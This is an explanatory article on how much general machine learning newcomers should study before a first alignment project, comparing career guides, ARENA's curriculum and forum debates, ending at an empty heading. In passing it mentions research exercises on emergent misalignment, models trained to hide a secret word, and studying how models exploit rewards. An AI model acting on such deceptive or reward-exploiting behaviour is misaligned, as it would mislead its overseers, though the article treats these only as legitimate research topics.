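# How much general machine learning to learn before starting alignment work

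## What counts as general machine learning, and what does alignment work use?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data. A programmer sets up a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure tunes them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are built this way. Because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, it can't be read off the code. AI alignment is the field that studies whether such systems do what people intend, how to check this, and how to bring it about.

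Most alignment experiments apply machine-learning tools to machine-learning systems, so a newcomer has to decide how much general machine learning to study before a first safety project. "General" here means what mainstream courses teach regardless of application. Advisers disagree about how much to study, partly because people mean different things by "the basics".

### Five layers

No official syllabus exists and courses cut the subject up differently, but for deciding what to study, five layers work well enough.

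The first is Python, the programming language most researchers in the field use, together with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. PyTorch's basic object is the tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions, and researchers spend a surprising share of their daily work getting tensors into the right shape. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith set the modest target of building a linear regression that runs on a graphics processor. (Neel Nanda does interpretability research at Google DeepMind.) They also warn that beginners cause themselves the most trouble in PyTorch when rearranging and multiplying tensors.

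Mathematics is the second layer, which in practice means linear algebra, probability and calculus. Linear algebra treats a list of numbers as a point or direction in a space, and a matrix as a map between spaces. Probability covers averages, spread and likelihood. Calculus supplies the gradient, which gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and the chain rule, for differentiating nested functions. Nanda and Smith want a deep, intuitive grasp of linear algebra and only the basics of the other two. *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for people entering the field, ranks all the mathematics well below programming and practical machine learning. Some of that difference arises because Nanda and Smith write for one kind of alignment work and 80,000 Hours writes for all kinds.

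Core practice, the third layer, is the set of habits for telling a real result from an accident. Researchers fit the model on training data, choose its settings on validation data, and hold back test data for a final check. The loss is the number that training reduces. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A baseline is the simpler method or control condition that a result must beat to be meaningful. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, 2020) includes good performance on data outside the training set in its short summary of the purpose of machine learning. Much of this layer is craft. *Hacker's guide to DL* (Isola, 2024), a lecture in an MIT deep-learning course, covers data, optimisation, evaluation and debugging, and opens with a disclaimer that its contents are Isola's opinions and anecdotes.

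Fourth comes deep learning, which means neural networks with many stages of computation. Their usual training method is gradient descent, which repeats one small update,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Backpropagation is the efficient way of computing that gradient, and it amounts to the chain rule applied backwards through the network. The architecture that matters most for current language models is the transformer. It turns each piece of text into a vector, lets the vectors at different positions exchange information (the "attention" step), transforms each one separately, repeats this many times, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text.

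The last layer is a group of specialities: computer vision; classical statistical models such as regression and decision trees; and reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This layer overlaps with the others. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp of four to five weeks whose exercises anyone can use for free. Its fundamentals chapter includes convolutional networks, a computer-vision architecture, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). The chapter uses them because they are manageable to build and train, and a student who works through them mostly learns the first, third and fourth layers.

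### Three kinds of alignment work

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A typical small project is a truth probe, and the February 2026 post *New ARENA material* offers one as an exercise of a day or two, following work by Marks and Tegmark. The newcomer feeds a language model a few hundred statements, half of them true, and stores for each one the vector $h$ that the model computes at some chosen stage. Then they fit a formula

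$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

on most of the statements, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and try it on the rest. Suppose the probe does much better than chance, and also beats a classifier that sees only the words. Then the vectors carry information about truth, or about something that happens to go along with truth in that set of statements. Ruling out the second reading is most of the work.

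Evaluations are tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. ARENA has its students write a multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models with Inspect, a testing library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Such a benchmark might have 200 questions in which the user first asserts a wrong answer, to measure how often the model agrees. Suppose one model agrees on 60 per cent of them and another on 65. The standard error of a share $p$ over $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, about 3.5 percentage points here. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is just under 5 points, so a 5-point difference is weak evidence that the models differ. A student doing this project needs to know to compute the standard error, but doesn't need backpropagation.

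Training-based alignment work trains models either to change their behaviour or to give them known faults that can be studied. *New ARENA material* has exercises on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data) on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. A first project might fine-tune a small model on bad advice in one subject, fine-tune a second copy on good advice in the same format as a control, and have another language model grade both on general questions. The exercises use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

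Laboratories do the same kind of thing at greater expense. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained three models that differed in their documents. One was given "alignment documents" and another "misalignment documents". Before comparing the models' alignment, the researchers tested all three on science and programming problems and found no significant difference in general ability. This check is core practice because, without it, a gap in alignment scores might only reflect one model being worse at answering questions.

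| Layer | Truth probe (interpretability) | Multiple-choice test (evaluations) | Model with a known fault (training-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and PyTorch | Both | Python, hardly any PyTorch | Both |
| Mathematics | Linear algebra, some probability | Probability | A little of everything |
| Core practice | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Deep learning | Transformer internals | Little | Gradient descent, outline of the transformer |
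| Specialised areas | Logistic regression (the probe itself) | None | None, unless the training uses rewards |

These entries are inferred from the steps of each project, and other projects of the same kind would have different entries in some cells. For example, an evaluation of a model's skill at computer vision needs some knowledge of computer vision. Course designers may also think more machine learning is needed than the steps suggest. *New ARENA material* recommends building a transformer from scratch before any of its exercise sets, including the one on evaluations with investigator agents, which are models that question other models. Nanda and Smith would expect the largest difference in the deep-learning row. They write that in ordinary machine learning one can often get away with treating the model as a black box. Interpretability researchers can't, because they study what happens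 inside the model.

### The two positions

The strongest version of foundation-first advice is to study general machine learning in order, up to and including deep learning, before attempting a safety project. The reasoning is that beginners can't look up ideas they don't know exist, and a result they can't check has little value. 80,000 Hours comes close to this when it puts learning about machine learning and neural networks before any subfield of deep learning.

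The case for just-in-time learning is that any one project uses a small part of machine learning, and nobody can tell in advance which part. Under this approach, a newcomer learns enough to run a first experiment, starts, and learns further topics as the project requires them. Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) tells readers to "learn the absolute minimal basics as quickly as possible" and then go straight to learning by doing research. The choice between learning foundations first and learning them as needed is older than alignment work. Deisenroth and colleagues describe a bottom-up and a top-down way of reading their textbook.

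The two camps are closer than they sound. Nanda's "minimal basics" assume Python and introductory machine learning, and include coding a transformer from scratch, which many people with a computer science degree have never done. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they will learn a huge amount on the job and should find out what a role requires before investing hundreds of hours. In the forum thread *Build knowledge base first or backchain* ("backchain" means to work backwards from a problem to the knowledge it needs), one person who admits a heavy bias towards study suggests learning linear algebra and probability in their own right and looking up much of the rest as needed. Another, who thinks long reading lists put too much background before work on the problem, also wants linear algebra and basic probability first, plus algorithms. Courses also fall between the two camps. MIT AI Alignment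 starts its introductory course with self-paced fundamentals. ARENA makes its week on neural networks optional for people who know the material, but strongly recommends that they attend.

This advice comes from mentors, course designers and forum members, and none of it is backed by measurements. Almost all of them recommend some foundation, but they differ over how much to learn and in what order. 80,000 Hours comes closest to an exception, saying that a strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs right away without a machine-learning background. Someone hired that way usually has colleagues who can catch their mistakes, unlike someone working alone on a first project.

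### Noticed gaps and unnoticed errors

A gap here means something the newcomer needs to know for the project but doesn't. Some gaps stop the work. For example, the code crashes because two tensors have incompatible shapes, or the newcomer can't read an equation in a paper. In these cases the newcomer knows that something is missing, and often roughly what, so an afternoon of reading may fix it.

Other gaps lead to unnoticed errors, where the code runs but gives a plausible, wrong result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) draws a similar distinction between crash bugs, which cause obvious failures such as exceptions, hangs and memory errors, and silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs, wrong gradients or worse performance without raising an error. Karpathy, writing from experience in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), said that a misconfigured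 network will "throw exceptions only if you're lucky", and that most of the time it trains but works slightly worse.

A small example shows how well such an error can hide. PyTorch's standard loss for classification expects raw scores and converts them to probabilities itself, by a function called softmax. A beginner who knows that a classifier should output probabilities may apply softmax first, so that the conversion happens twice. With ten classes the loss starts near $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, as it should. But the scores now lie between 0 and 1, so even a perfect classifier can't get the loss below

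$$-\ln\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 1.46.$$

The beginner sees the loss fall from 2.30 towards 1.46 and level off, so the model appears to have learned all it can.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) examined 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, including the double softmax. Six were questions, not bugs. Of the remaining 22, 13 raised an exception and 9 (41 per cent) were silent. With so few cases, the true share of silent bugs could easily be anywhere between about a quarter and 60 per cent. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) cites earlier studies that put it above 60 per cent. Counts from a help forum probably underestimate silent bugs, since people only ask about a problem once they have noticed that something is wrong.

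Evaluations can also fail silently. *Ekka* (2026) examines silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that researchers use to run language models. In one common pattern, the model's text looks fine but its benchmark scores fall below a baseline. Of the errors, 25.5 per cent came from how the software defined or configured the model, including the use of wrong chat templates (the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins). An evaluator who misses such an error will report that the model is less capable than it is.

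Experts write silent bugs too, so these figures don't measure the gaps in newcomers' knowledge. Gwardys's checking tool found such a bug in timm, a widely used library of image models, where a model's prediction for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the same batch. More study might not have prevented it.

Even so, the distinction matters a great deal to the dispute, because just-in-time learning depends on learners discovering during a project what they don't know. They can fill the gaps they notice as they go, and studying everything beforehand wastes time on topics that may never come up. But when they don't notice an error, nothing prompts them to go and learn, and they may write up the result. So the case for learning foundations first is strongest for knowledge that prevents or reveals unnoticed errors, and fairly weak for the rest of the syllabus.

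That knowledge may be a small part of the whole. A tool that inspects only the model could not detect six of Gwardys's nine silent bugs. Of these six, he names a running loss that the code never resets, inputs and labels shuffled separately, and an accuracy score computed on mismatched shapes. With mismatched shapes, PyTorch can compare every prediction with every label, so that a perfect classifier on two equally common classes scores 50 per cent. Understanding these bugs takes no advanced mathematics. They belong to the first and third layers, and simple checks, such as running the scoring code on answers known to be right, expose several of them. A newcomer who has learned to make such checks can catch some silent errors without having studied their causes beforehand. Newcomers still need to learn before the project which checks to run, but this takes much less time than a full course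 in machine learning.

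## How much machine learning do career guides tell newcomers to learn first?

Neel Nanda tells newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month, about 200 working hours, on the basics before they start doing research. Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) puts original experiments at the end of a seven-level programme that he expected to take 700 to 1,400 hours. The first six levels account for 600 to 1,200 of those hours, three to six times Nanda's month. Most of the difference comes from what each writer assumes the reader already knows and what each counts as a project.

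These figures are judgements by people in very different positions. Nanda writes as a mentor who has supervised many beginners, and Mukobi wrote as a student who hoped to enter the field. ARENA's organisers set entry conditions for a bootcamp they had already run eight times, and 80,000 Hours calls its review a "medium-depth investigation".

### Nanda's month

Nanda's guide, updated in September 2025, has three stages. The first is a month of full-time study of the basics, though part-time learners may take longer and people with a head start should move on sooner. At ten hours a week, the month's 200 hours would take 20 weeks, or nearly five months. The second stage is two to four weeks of mini-projects, which are research exercises of one to five days done to learn rather than to publish. The third consists of one- to two-week sprints that may grow into full projects.

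On top of the basic Python and introductory machine-learning concepts that he takes as given, he marks as essential:

- linear algebra, to the point of thinking fluently in vectors and matrices;
- enough PyTorch to write a simple transformer from scratch;
- four interpretability techniques, well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model;
- one software library for interpretability experiments, plus the first three sections of ARENA's introductory interpretability exercises.

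The truth probe is an example of the first technique, linear probes. The second, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. The third uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into many parts, only a few of them active at a time. The reader has to be able to use a sparse autoencoder but doesn't have to train one. The fourth technique is to look up which texts make a given part of the model respond most strongly.

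Nanda lists two further techniques as "nice-to-have": steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state, and direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of the model contributed to the choice of the next word. He covers probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus in one line, and advises against learning other mathematics unless the reader enjoys it. He wants readers to skim most papers and study at least one closely, and warns that academic types tend to spend months reading papers before they write any code. He lets readers look things up or get help from an AI assistant while coding, as long as they can explain the core of each technique correctly.

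Data splits, overfitting and baselines are missing from Nanda's essentials. He presumably counts them among the introductory concepts the reader already knows, and he returns to baselines in the third stage. How large a gap this leaves depends on which introduction the reader used. In their older list of prerequisites, Nanda and Smith asked only for a "rough grounding" in machine learning. They thought the online course fast.ai took a fair bit more effort than necessary, and suggested one Andrej Karpathy video on neural networks as a shortcut. Someone who starts from that video may know what a gradient is without ever having held back a test set. A good exercise in coding a linear probe will teach some of this. Still, a plan this detailed ought to cover these practices explicitly, because errors in them can go unnoticed and do damage.

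### From mini-projects to sprints

The mini-projects start from published work. One of Nanda's suggestions is to replicate the finding that a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls whether it refuses a request, and to try the same method on a newer model. Another is to rebuild the truth probes on a newer model and look for statements they misclassify. A third uses models that a researcher trained to hide a secret word, and the newcomer tries to uncover the word by as many methods as possible. Nanda steers beginners away from projects that need a lot of computing power or build on a highly technical paper. He also advises them to spend at least an hour after each mini-project going over what went wrong.

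Newcomers are supposed to do their just-in-time learning at this stage, and Nanda says it is "totally fine" to stop for half a day to learn some background. His 200-hour month implies about 46 hours a week, and at that pace the mini-projects take roughly 90 to 185 hours. A newcomer has therefore put in up to 385 hours before the sprints begin, nearly half of them on mini-projects.

In the third stage, the newcomer decides after every sprint whether to continue, and Nanda advises dropping the project unless it looks truly promising. Public write-ups also start to matter at this stage, as do skills that take longer to learn, such as setting priorities.

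Nanda orders the stages by how quickly beginners get feedback on each skill. They find out within minutes or hours whether experiment code runs, but need weeks to learn whether they chose the right experiment and months to learn whether their research ideas are any good. So he tells beginners to practise the fast skills and borrow a project idea, because research taste (the judgement needed to pick promising questions, scope them and set priorities) comes later. This order is sensible, but running and debugging experiments is not entirely a fast skill. Nanda rates spotting subtle bugs as medium to slow, so a beginner can get quick, encouraging feedback from code that is wrong.

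The month is an upper limit, and some people start much earlier. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda replied that many applicants to his stream of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, are completely new to interpretability. They try a small project over a weekend, and he expects them to learn more about whether they like the work that way than by reading many papers.

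### Counting the hours on other routes

Mukobi's seven levels cover the arguments about AI risk, software engineering, machine learning, deep learning, transformers, reimplementing papers, and original experiments. He gives each one 100 to 200 hours, as "a very rough estimate". The whole programme would take 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or four to eight months at 40 hours a week.

Mukobi's plan puts foundations first, but it is more hands-on than the totals suggest. Mukobi splits each level about evenly between reading or watching and building or testing. The deep-learning level includes one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each. On the transformer level, the learner writes a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, loads the published weights into it, and checks that it gives the same results as the original. A transformer with a subtle bug will usually fail this check. Learners write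 a good deal of code before they start their own safety research.

He admitted that he had not done the whole plan himself, and he called the guide "kind of fake" because nobody learns in tidy levels. One reader replied that he had been working on the first, third and fourth levels at once and had planned to jump from the fourth to the sixth.

Mukobi later recommended much less study. He tells people interested in empirical safety research to take one or two classes in the fundamentals and then do many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor, and he warns them to "beware of studying too much". The classes would take 100 to 400 hours if each takes as long as one of his old levels. For readers who already have some coding, calculus and linear algebra, he outlines a 12-hour crash course, with five hours on intuition for machine learning, three on backpropagation, and four on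 transformers and language models. He was by then a researcher in the field, so his shift towards less study deserves some weight. But he was writing for somewhat different readers, and he doesn't say that experience changed his mind.

ARENA gets people to a project in about the same time as Nanda, with more supervision. For its ninth run, from 5 October to 6 November 2026, the organisers looked for applicants who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They didn't ask for a background in machine learning. Applicants took a coding test and an interview, and those who got in received about eight hours of preparation on PyTorch, einops (a library for rearranging tensors) and linear algebra.

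The bootcamp opens with an optional week on deep-learning fundamentals. The next three weeks cover transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, and the last week is for a project. At 40 hours a week, a participant starts the project after about 130 hours of preparation, or 170 with the optional week. These hours aren't equivalent to hours of studying alone, since participants program in pairs with help from teaching assistants.

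The 80,000 Hours review starts complete beginners with a small Python program that reminds them to take a break, followed by the mathematics and then a first neural network that classifies handwritten characters. It doesn't say how much machine learning to learn in total.

80,000 Hours based the review largely on Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Rogers-Smith thinks people learn machine learning most easily in a research environment, so they should first learn only enough to get into one. By his standard, that means they can talk sensibly about the main areas of deep learning and know one of them in depth, for example from reading ten or more of its main papers or replicating some.

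| Guide | Date | Intended reader | Assumed knowledge | Study before the first project | Sign that it is time to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's guide | September 2025 | Newcomers to interpretability | Basic Python, introductory machine learning | Up to 200 hours | A working month has passed |
| ARENA | 2026 | People moving into technical safety work | Good Python; some linear algebra, calculus and probability | About 130 to 170 hours | The timetable reaches the project week |
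| 80,000 Hours | Undated | People considering a career in technical safety research | None for the first steps | No total | None for a project; for a job, reproducing a paper |
| Mukobi's levels | September 2022 | Future research engineers, from zero | None | 500 to 1,000 hours before reimplementing papers; 600 to 1,200 before original experiments | Concrete goals for each level |
| Mukobi's later advice | After 2022 | People interested in empirical safety research | Some coding and mathematics for the crash course | One or two classes, perhaps 100 to 400 hours | The classes are over |
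| Rogers-Smith | 2022 | People not yet working on alignment | The arguments for working on it | No total | Breadth across deep learning and depth in one area |

The hours for ARENA and for Mukobi's later advice are based on the conversions above. Nanda and ARENA have people move on after a set time, while the 2022 guides have them move on once they show signs of skill. A time limit helps people who never feel ready, but it works less well for slow starters, who may not be able to code a probe by the end of the month.

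### What the reader already knows

Mukobi starts from zero and Nanda doesn't, so their totals can't be compared directly. Of the 600 to 1,200 hours that Mukobi puts before original experiments, 100 to 200 go to the arguments about AI risk, which Nanda leaves out of his basics. Software engineering and introductory machine learning take another 200 to 400, and Nanda expects his readers to arrive with both. The level on reimplementing papers takes 100 to 200, but Nanda would call that work a mini-project. Without these, only deep learning and transformers are left:

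$$(600\text{ to }1{,}200) - (400\text{ to }800) = 200\text{ to }400 \text{ hours}.$$

Nanda allows up to 200 hours for roughly the same material plus the interpretability techniques. The difference was initially 400 to 1,000 hours and is now between 0 and 200.

This calculation may understate how much Nanda and Mukobi disagree. It assumes that Nanda's "introductory concepts" cover all of Mukobi's third level, which includes decision trees, clustering and regularisation (ways of discouraging a model from overfitting). If one Karpathy video is enough, as Nanda and Smith's list suggests, then most of that level is study that only Mukobi asks for, and the difference rises to between 100 and 400 hours. Better tools may explain some of the remaining difference. Mukobi made his estimate in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas Nanda expects his readers to use AI assistants throughout.

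How much a newcomer has to study depends more on what they already know than on which guide they choose. On Mukobi's figures, a chemist who has never programmed needs 200 to 400 hours of software engineering and introductory machine learning to meet Nanda's starting conditions, so the 200-hour route takes her 400 to 600 hours in total. She probably couldn't pass ARENA's coding test until she had done the programming part. A software engineer who once took a machine-learning course could begin Nanda's month immediately and might finish early.

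The guides roughly agree after this adjustment, but that is only weak evidence that they are right, because the six guides borrow from one another and are closer to two or three independent opinions. Rogers-Smith thanks Nanda for helping him start and says he copied material from Nanda and several others. Mukobi lists Rogers-Smith's guide among his sources, and 80,000 Hours adapted that guide. Nanda sends his readers to ARENA's exercises.

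The guides disagree about breadth. In 2022 Mukobi wanted learners to know a wide range of architectures and try unfamiliar subfields, because someone who specializes early may miss a niche that suits them better or lack skills that employers want. ARENA's optional week also covers a wide range of topics, including networks that generate images. Nanda wants breadth too, but within interpretability. He leaves out nearly everything that an interpretability project won't use, and says that a quick project is among the best ways to find out whether the field suits someone.

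His advice seems better for people who already lean towards interpretability. If they turn out to dislike it, what they learned about linear algebra, PyTorch and transformers will still be useful in most other empirical alignment work, and they will have lost only the time spent on specialised techniques. For someone with no preference yet, a course like ARENA's, which spends a week on each of several areas, is a quick way to form one.

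### A first project is not a job

Much of the 80,000 Hours review is about getting hired, which takes far longer than getting started. The review says that skilling up may take several years, though some exceptionally talented people have moved over from other quantitative fields in under a year. It also gives a rough test for research engineers from Google DeepMind's safety team, who said they would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper "in a few hundred hours". Reproducing a single paper could therefore take longer than Nanda's month. A hiring manager at Anthropic suggested a different test, which was whether someone could add a complex new feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

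The DeepMind test comes from a 2022 hiring post, and it caused some confusion even then. A reader of Mukobi's guide objected to its target of 10 to 20 hours for reimplementing a paper, citing DeepMind's few hundred hours. Mukobi no longer gives the target at that level and says only that the learner should work "efficiently". The time needed depends heavily on the paper and on how much of it one tries to reproduce, so neither number is a very useful milestone unless someone experienced has picked the paper.

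In a footnote, Nanda makes the same distinction between starting and being employable. His curriculum prepares people for independent research, and he thinks this is often enough for academic labs. Most industry labs set a significantly higher engineering bar because their researchers work in a large, complex codebase with hundreds of colleagues. The skills for this take much longer to learn, so his "200 hours" is not an estimate of the preparation needed for a job at an AI company.

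But the extra skill that industry wants is mostly software engineering, which more machine learning courses won't teach. Rogers-Smith quotes someone at Anthropic saying, "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that"; the hard part was having long experience of writing code. This explains why 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers to apply straight away but tells others to expect years of preparation.

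Research programmes are more flexible than employers about applicants' backgrounds. LASR Labs, in London, has no specific experience requirement for its winter 2027 round. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. The organisers do expect successful applicants to have some relevant achievements, such as research in a related area, so a finished project may help applicants more than another course.

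### Evaluations and training-based alignment

Nanda's guide is for interpretability, and neither of the other two areas has an equally well-known guide that lists essentials and limits hours. For evaluations, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for signs of deception, says that the work needs less background knowledge than many other fields and that newcomers can make meaningful contributions very early. Apollo knows the work well because it runs evaluations professionally, but it also has a reason to encourage recruits. Its claim does fit a simple multiple-choice test, which requires little knowledge of deep learning.

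ARENA's timetable is less encouraging, because evaluations come in the last taught week, after transformers and reinforcement learning. The organisers want people to attend every week because the material is interconnected, but that doesn't show that every evaluation project depends on the earlier weeks. Besides multiple-choice tests, the evaluations week covers language-model agents (models that take a series of actions with tools) and control (how to use a model safely when one can't trust it). Someone whose first project is a 200-question test could reasonably start with the evaluations material and go back for the rest.

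The study time needed for training-based alignment is harder to estimate because the projects differ so much. The same bootcamp introduces models with known faults in its week on transformers and interpretability, before any reinforcement learning, so a participant could be working with one after 50 to 90 hours, including preparatory work. A separate week covers training with rewards, starting with the fundamentals of reinforcement learning and moving on to training language models from human feedback. A newcomer can therefore fine-tune a small model on bad advice before learning reinforcement learning, but needs it to study how a model learns to exploit its reward. Nanda's essentials don't cover reinforcement learning.

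## Is it better to start with the foundations or with a project?

A newcomer can spend the same 300 hours on general machine learning either before a first safety project or during it. The career guides give plenty of detail about the hours but much less about why one order should work better.

People have argued about the reasons on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. In *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, someone asked what mix of studying in advance and filling gaps as they come up leads to the deepest and quickest insights, and got three answers. CharlesRW acknowledges leaning heavily towards study. Thomas Kwa, who had spent about a year preparing for alignment work, prefers to learn most things when they're needed. Roman Leventov thinks the question has no answer until the asker names a goal. For instance, someone who wants a job at a large lab should learn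 whatever background the hiring manager values, while someone founding a company around one specific alignment idea needs more depth first. The thread is a good source of reasons, but all three answers rest on experience and judgement rather than evidence.

### Arguments for foundations

CharlesRW worries that people who learn a concept only because a project needs it will base their understanding on "non-central examples" and then struggle to use it elsewhere. For example, a newcomer might first meet logistic regression when she fits the truth probe to 300 statements, each represented by 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than statements, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. She sees 100 per cent accuracy on her training data every time and may take this as a sign of success. A typical textbook data set might have five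 measurements for each of a thousand patients, and a perfect score on it would be very surprising. A student who had started with data like that would at least question the probe's perfect score.

CharlesRW also counters this worry, saying that people who learn through a project always know what an idea means in their own case, while people who study topics in order risk seeing only typical examples. The newcomer with the probe could also discover her mistake in minutes by testing the probe on statements she had held back. So the worry seems serious for ideas that recur across projects, such as overfitting and probability, but minor for a technique she may use once.

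Ordered study also shows people which tools exist. Someone who has never heard of the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, won't search for it when they need an error bar on an unusual score. But finding out that a tool exists takes far less time than learning to use it, so this benefit supports a quick, wide survey more than a long course. CharlesRW recommends something similar for much of alignment theory, noting what each idea is about and coming back to it when necessary.

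The argument I'd expect a just-in-time learner to have most trouble with concerns gaps they can't see.

*Plan Your Broad-Strokes Journey Top-Down, But Carry Out the Granular Steps Bottom-Up*, a post about learning mathematics, warns that people who work backwards from a goal miss prerequisites because they don't know the subject. They keep getting stuck on the gaps, and most give up. The post recommends a well-sequenced calculus course instead.

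Calculus is a favourable case because teachers settled the order of its topics long ago. Kwa points out that students in a settled field learn exactly the mathematics that has proved useful, while students in an unsettled one might have to learn every subject that could turn out to matter. He thought interpretability was settling quickly, and Nanda's list of essentials is now close to a sequence. A newcomer to interpretability can follow that list, but someone working on an unusual question still has to plan their own sequence and should ask an experienced person to review it.

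### Arguments for starting with a project

Saving time is the most obvious argument for starting early, and a little algebra helps in judging it. Suppose a topic takes $c$ hours to learn, and the project needs it with probability $p$. Learning it late costs an extra $d$ hours, for the interruption and any work the newcomer has to redo. Studying it beforehand costs $c$ hours for certain, and waiting costs $p(c+d)$ on average, so advance study saves time when

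$$p > \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

If a topic takes ten hours to learn and not knowing it merely crashes the code, $d$ might be two hours, and studying it in advance is worthwhile only when the newcomer is more than 83 per cent sure of needing it. If not knowing it leads to an unnoticed error that wastes a 40-hour week, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented. The formula also leaves out forgetting, which favours waiting, and that learning one topic makes the next easier, which favours studying in order. If nobody ever finds the error, the harm is a false result, which can't be measured in hours.

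Most topics in a broad syllabus probably don't meet the higher threshold for any one project. The evaluation with 200 questions, for example, doesn't require knowledge of convolutional networks. But nobody seems to have counted how much alignment researchers use of a typical course, so the claim that most of it will never come up is an inference from what particular projects require.

Kwa cares more about feedback and advises newcomers to reach the point where they can repeatedly pose and solve small problems. He objects to long reading lists, referring to a study guide by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and takes his example from conceptual research. Someone who wants to give an AI system a property such as "conservatism" must first decide what the word should mean, and textbooks on probability, dynamical systems and economics won't settle that. The example is weaker evidence about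 empirical work, where textbook knowledge applies more directly. Kwa also says he already had most of the mathematics he lists as an obvious prerequisite, so he needed less preparation for his approach than many readers would.

Unnoticed errors give no such feedback, so Kwa's loop works well only when each small problem has an answer that the newcomer can check.

People often mix the two orders. In *deco's quick takes*, deco, who was partway through ARENA's fundamentals, recommends going slowly on foundations but quickly on everything else, then returning for detail when a real project requires it. The hard part is deciding which topics count as foundations. The formula suggests choosing topics that are likely to come up and where mistakes would have serious consequences.

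### Should ARENA replace its lessons with research sprints?

The same disagreement came up over ARENA, a real course. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who posts as lovkush, suggests replacing the course's taught weeks with four one-week research sprints. Three would cover interpretability, evaluations and training models with known faults. In the fourth, participants would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software. An optional week beforehand would cover practical matters such as setting up machines, estimating computing needs and coding with language models.

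Someone who has been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA thinks its exercises train the wrong skills. The exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests, while researchers have to decide for themselves what to run and whether to believe the result.

Under the proposal, applicants would still study the foundations, but alone at home. They would need to know the content of ARENA's exercise notebooks and pass a test on it, and ARENA would spend its time on research.

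JamesH, replying on behalf of ARENA, agrees that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective for people who had already learned the material. But he says people generally struggle to work through it alone, so few would qualify. He adds that newcomers already have many research programmes to choose from and relatively few that teach skills. A looser format would probably also need more help from teaching assistants to suit people at an early stage. Another commenter expects participants to arrive rusty and thinks they would spend the week lost without specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals.

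Lester has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, a two-week compressed version of ARENA in Oxford. He would like the sprints to be a next step after such a course. He thinks ARBOx gives people confidence and a sense of direction that would be hard to get from working through the same notebooks at home. In ARBOx's surveys, participants rated their agreement that it helped them develop technical skills at 9.15 out of 10 on average. Of the 19 who answered a question about length, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer.

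A former participant, sturb, disagrees and thinks most of the really valuable content would fit into a week, mainly how transformers work and parts of the interpretability material. Sturb says that solving the exercises hasn't made them noticeably better at research, and that anyone who needs the material from another week could learn its core in about a week. This is the clearest statement of just-in-time learning in the discussion, but sturb had already finished both ARENA and MATS, and people who know the basics find it hard to judge how they would have managed without them. A comment in *How could I have learned that faster* warns of the reverse mistake among people in mathematics and computer science, who often say they would have saved a lot of time if they had learned some complicated method first.

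A course can also leave gaps that participants don't notice. According to lovkush, ARENA usually gives participants the hyperparameters (settings, such as step size, that a programmer chooses before training). Participants have no time to practise tuning them or to learn how to tell whether bad settings explain a poor result. The course also covers data cleaning only briefly. Someone could finish it believing they had covered the foundations, then find that their first project requires both skills.

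Neither side can show that its format works better. lovkush acknowledges that the case for sprints rests largely on Nanda's advice. JamesH mentions an unpublished analysis in which attending ARENA made a difference for borderline applicants, but he says this might be because admission sends a signal to other programmes. Lester cautions that self-reports at the end of a programme can mislead.

A randomised trial would help, but ARENA would need more than two and a half years to enrol enough people. It takes about 25 people per cohort, three times a year, and would need roughly 100 in each of two formats to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between them.

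### What experiments on learning have found

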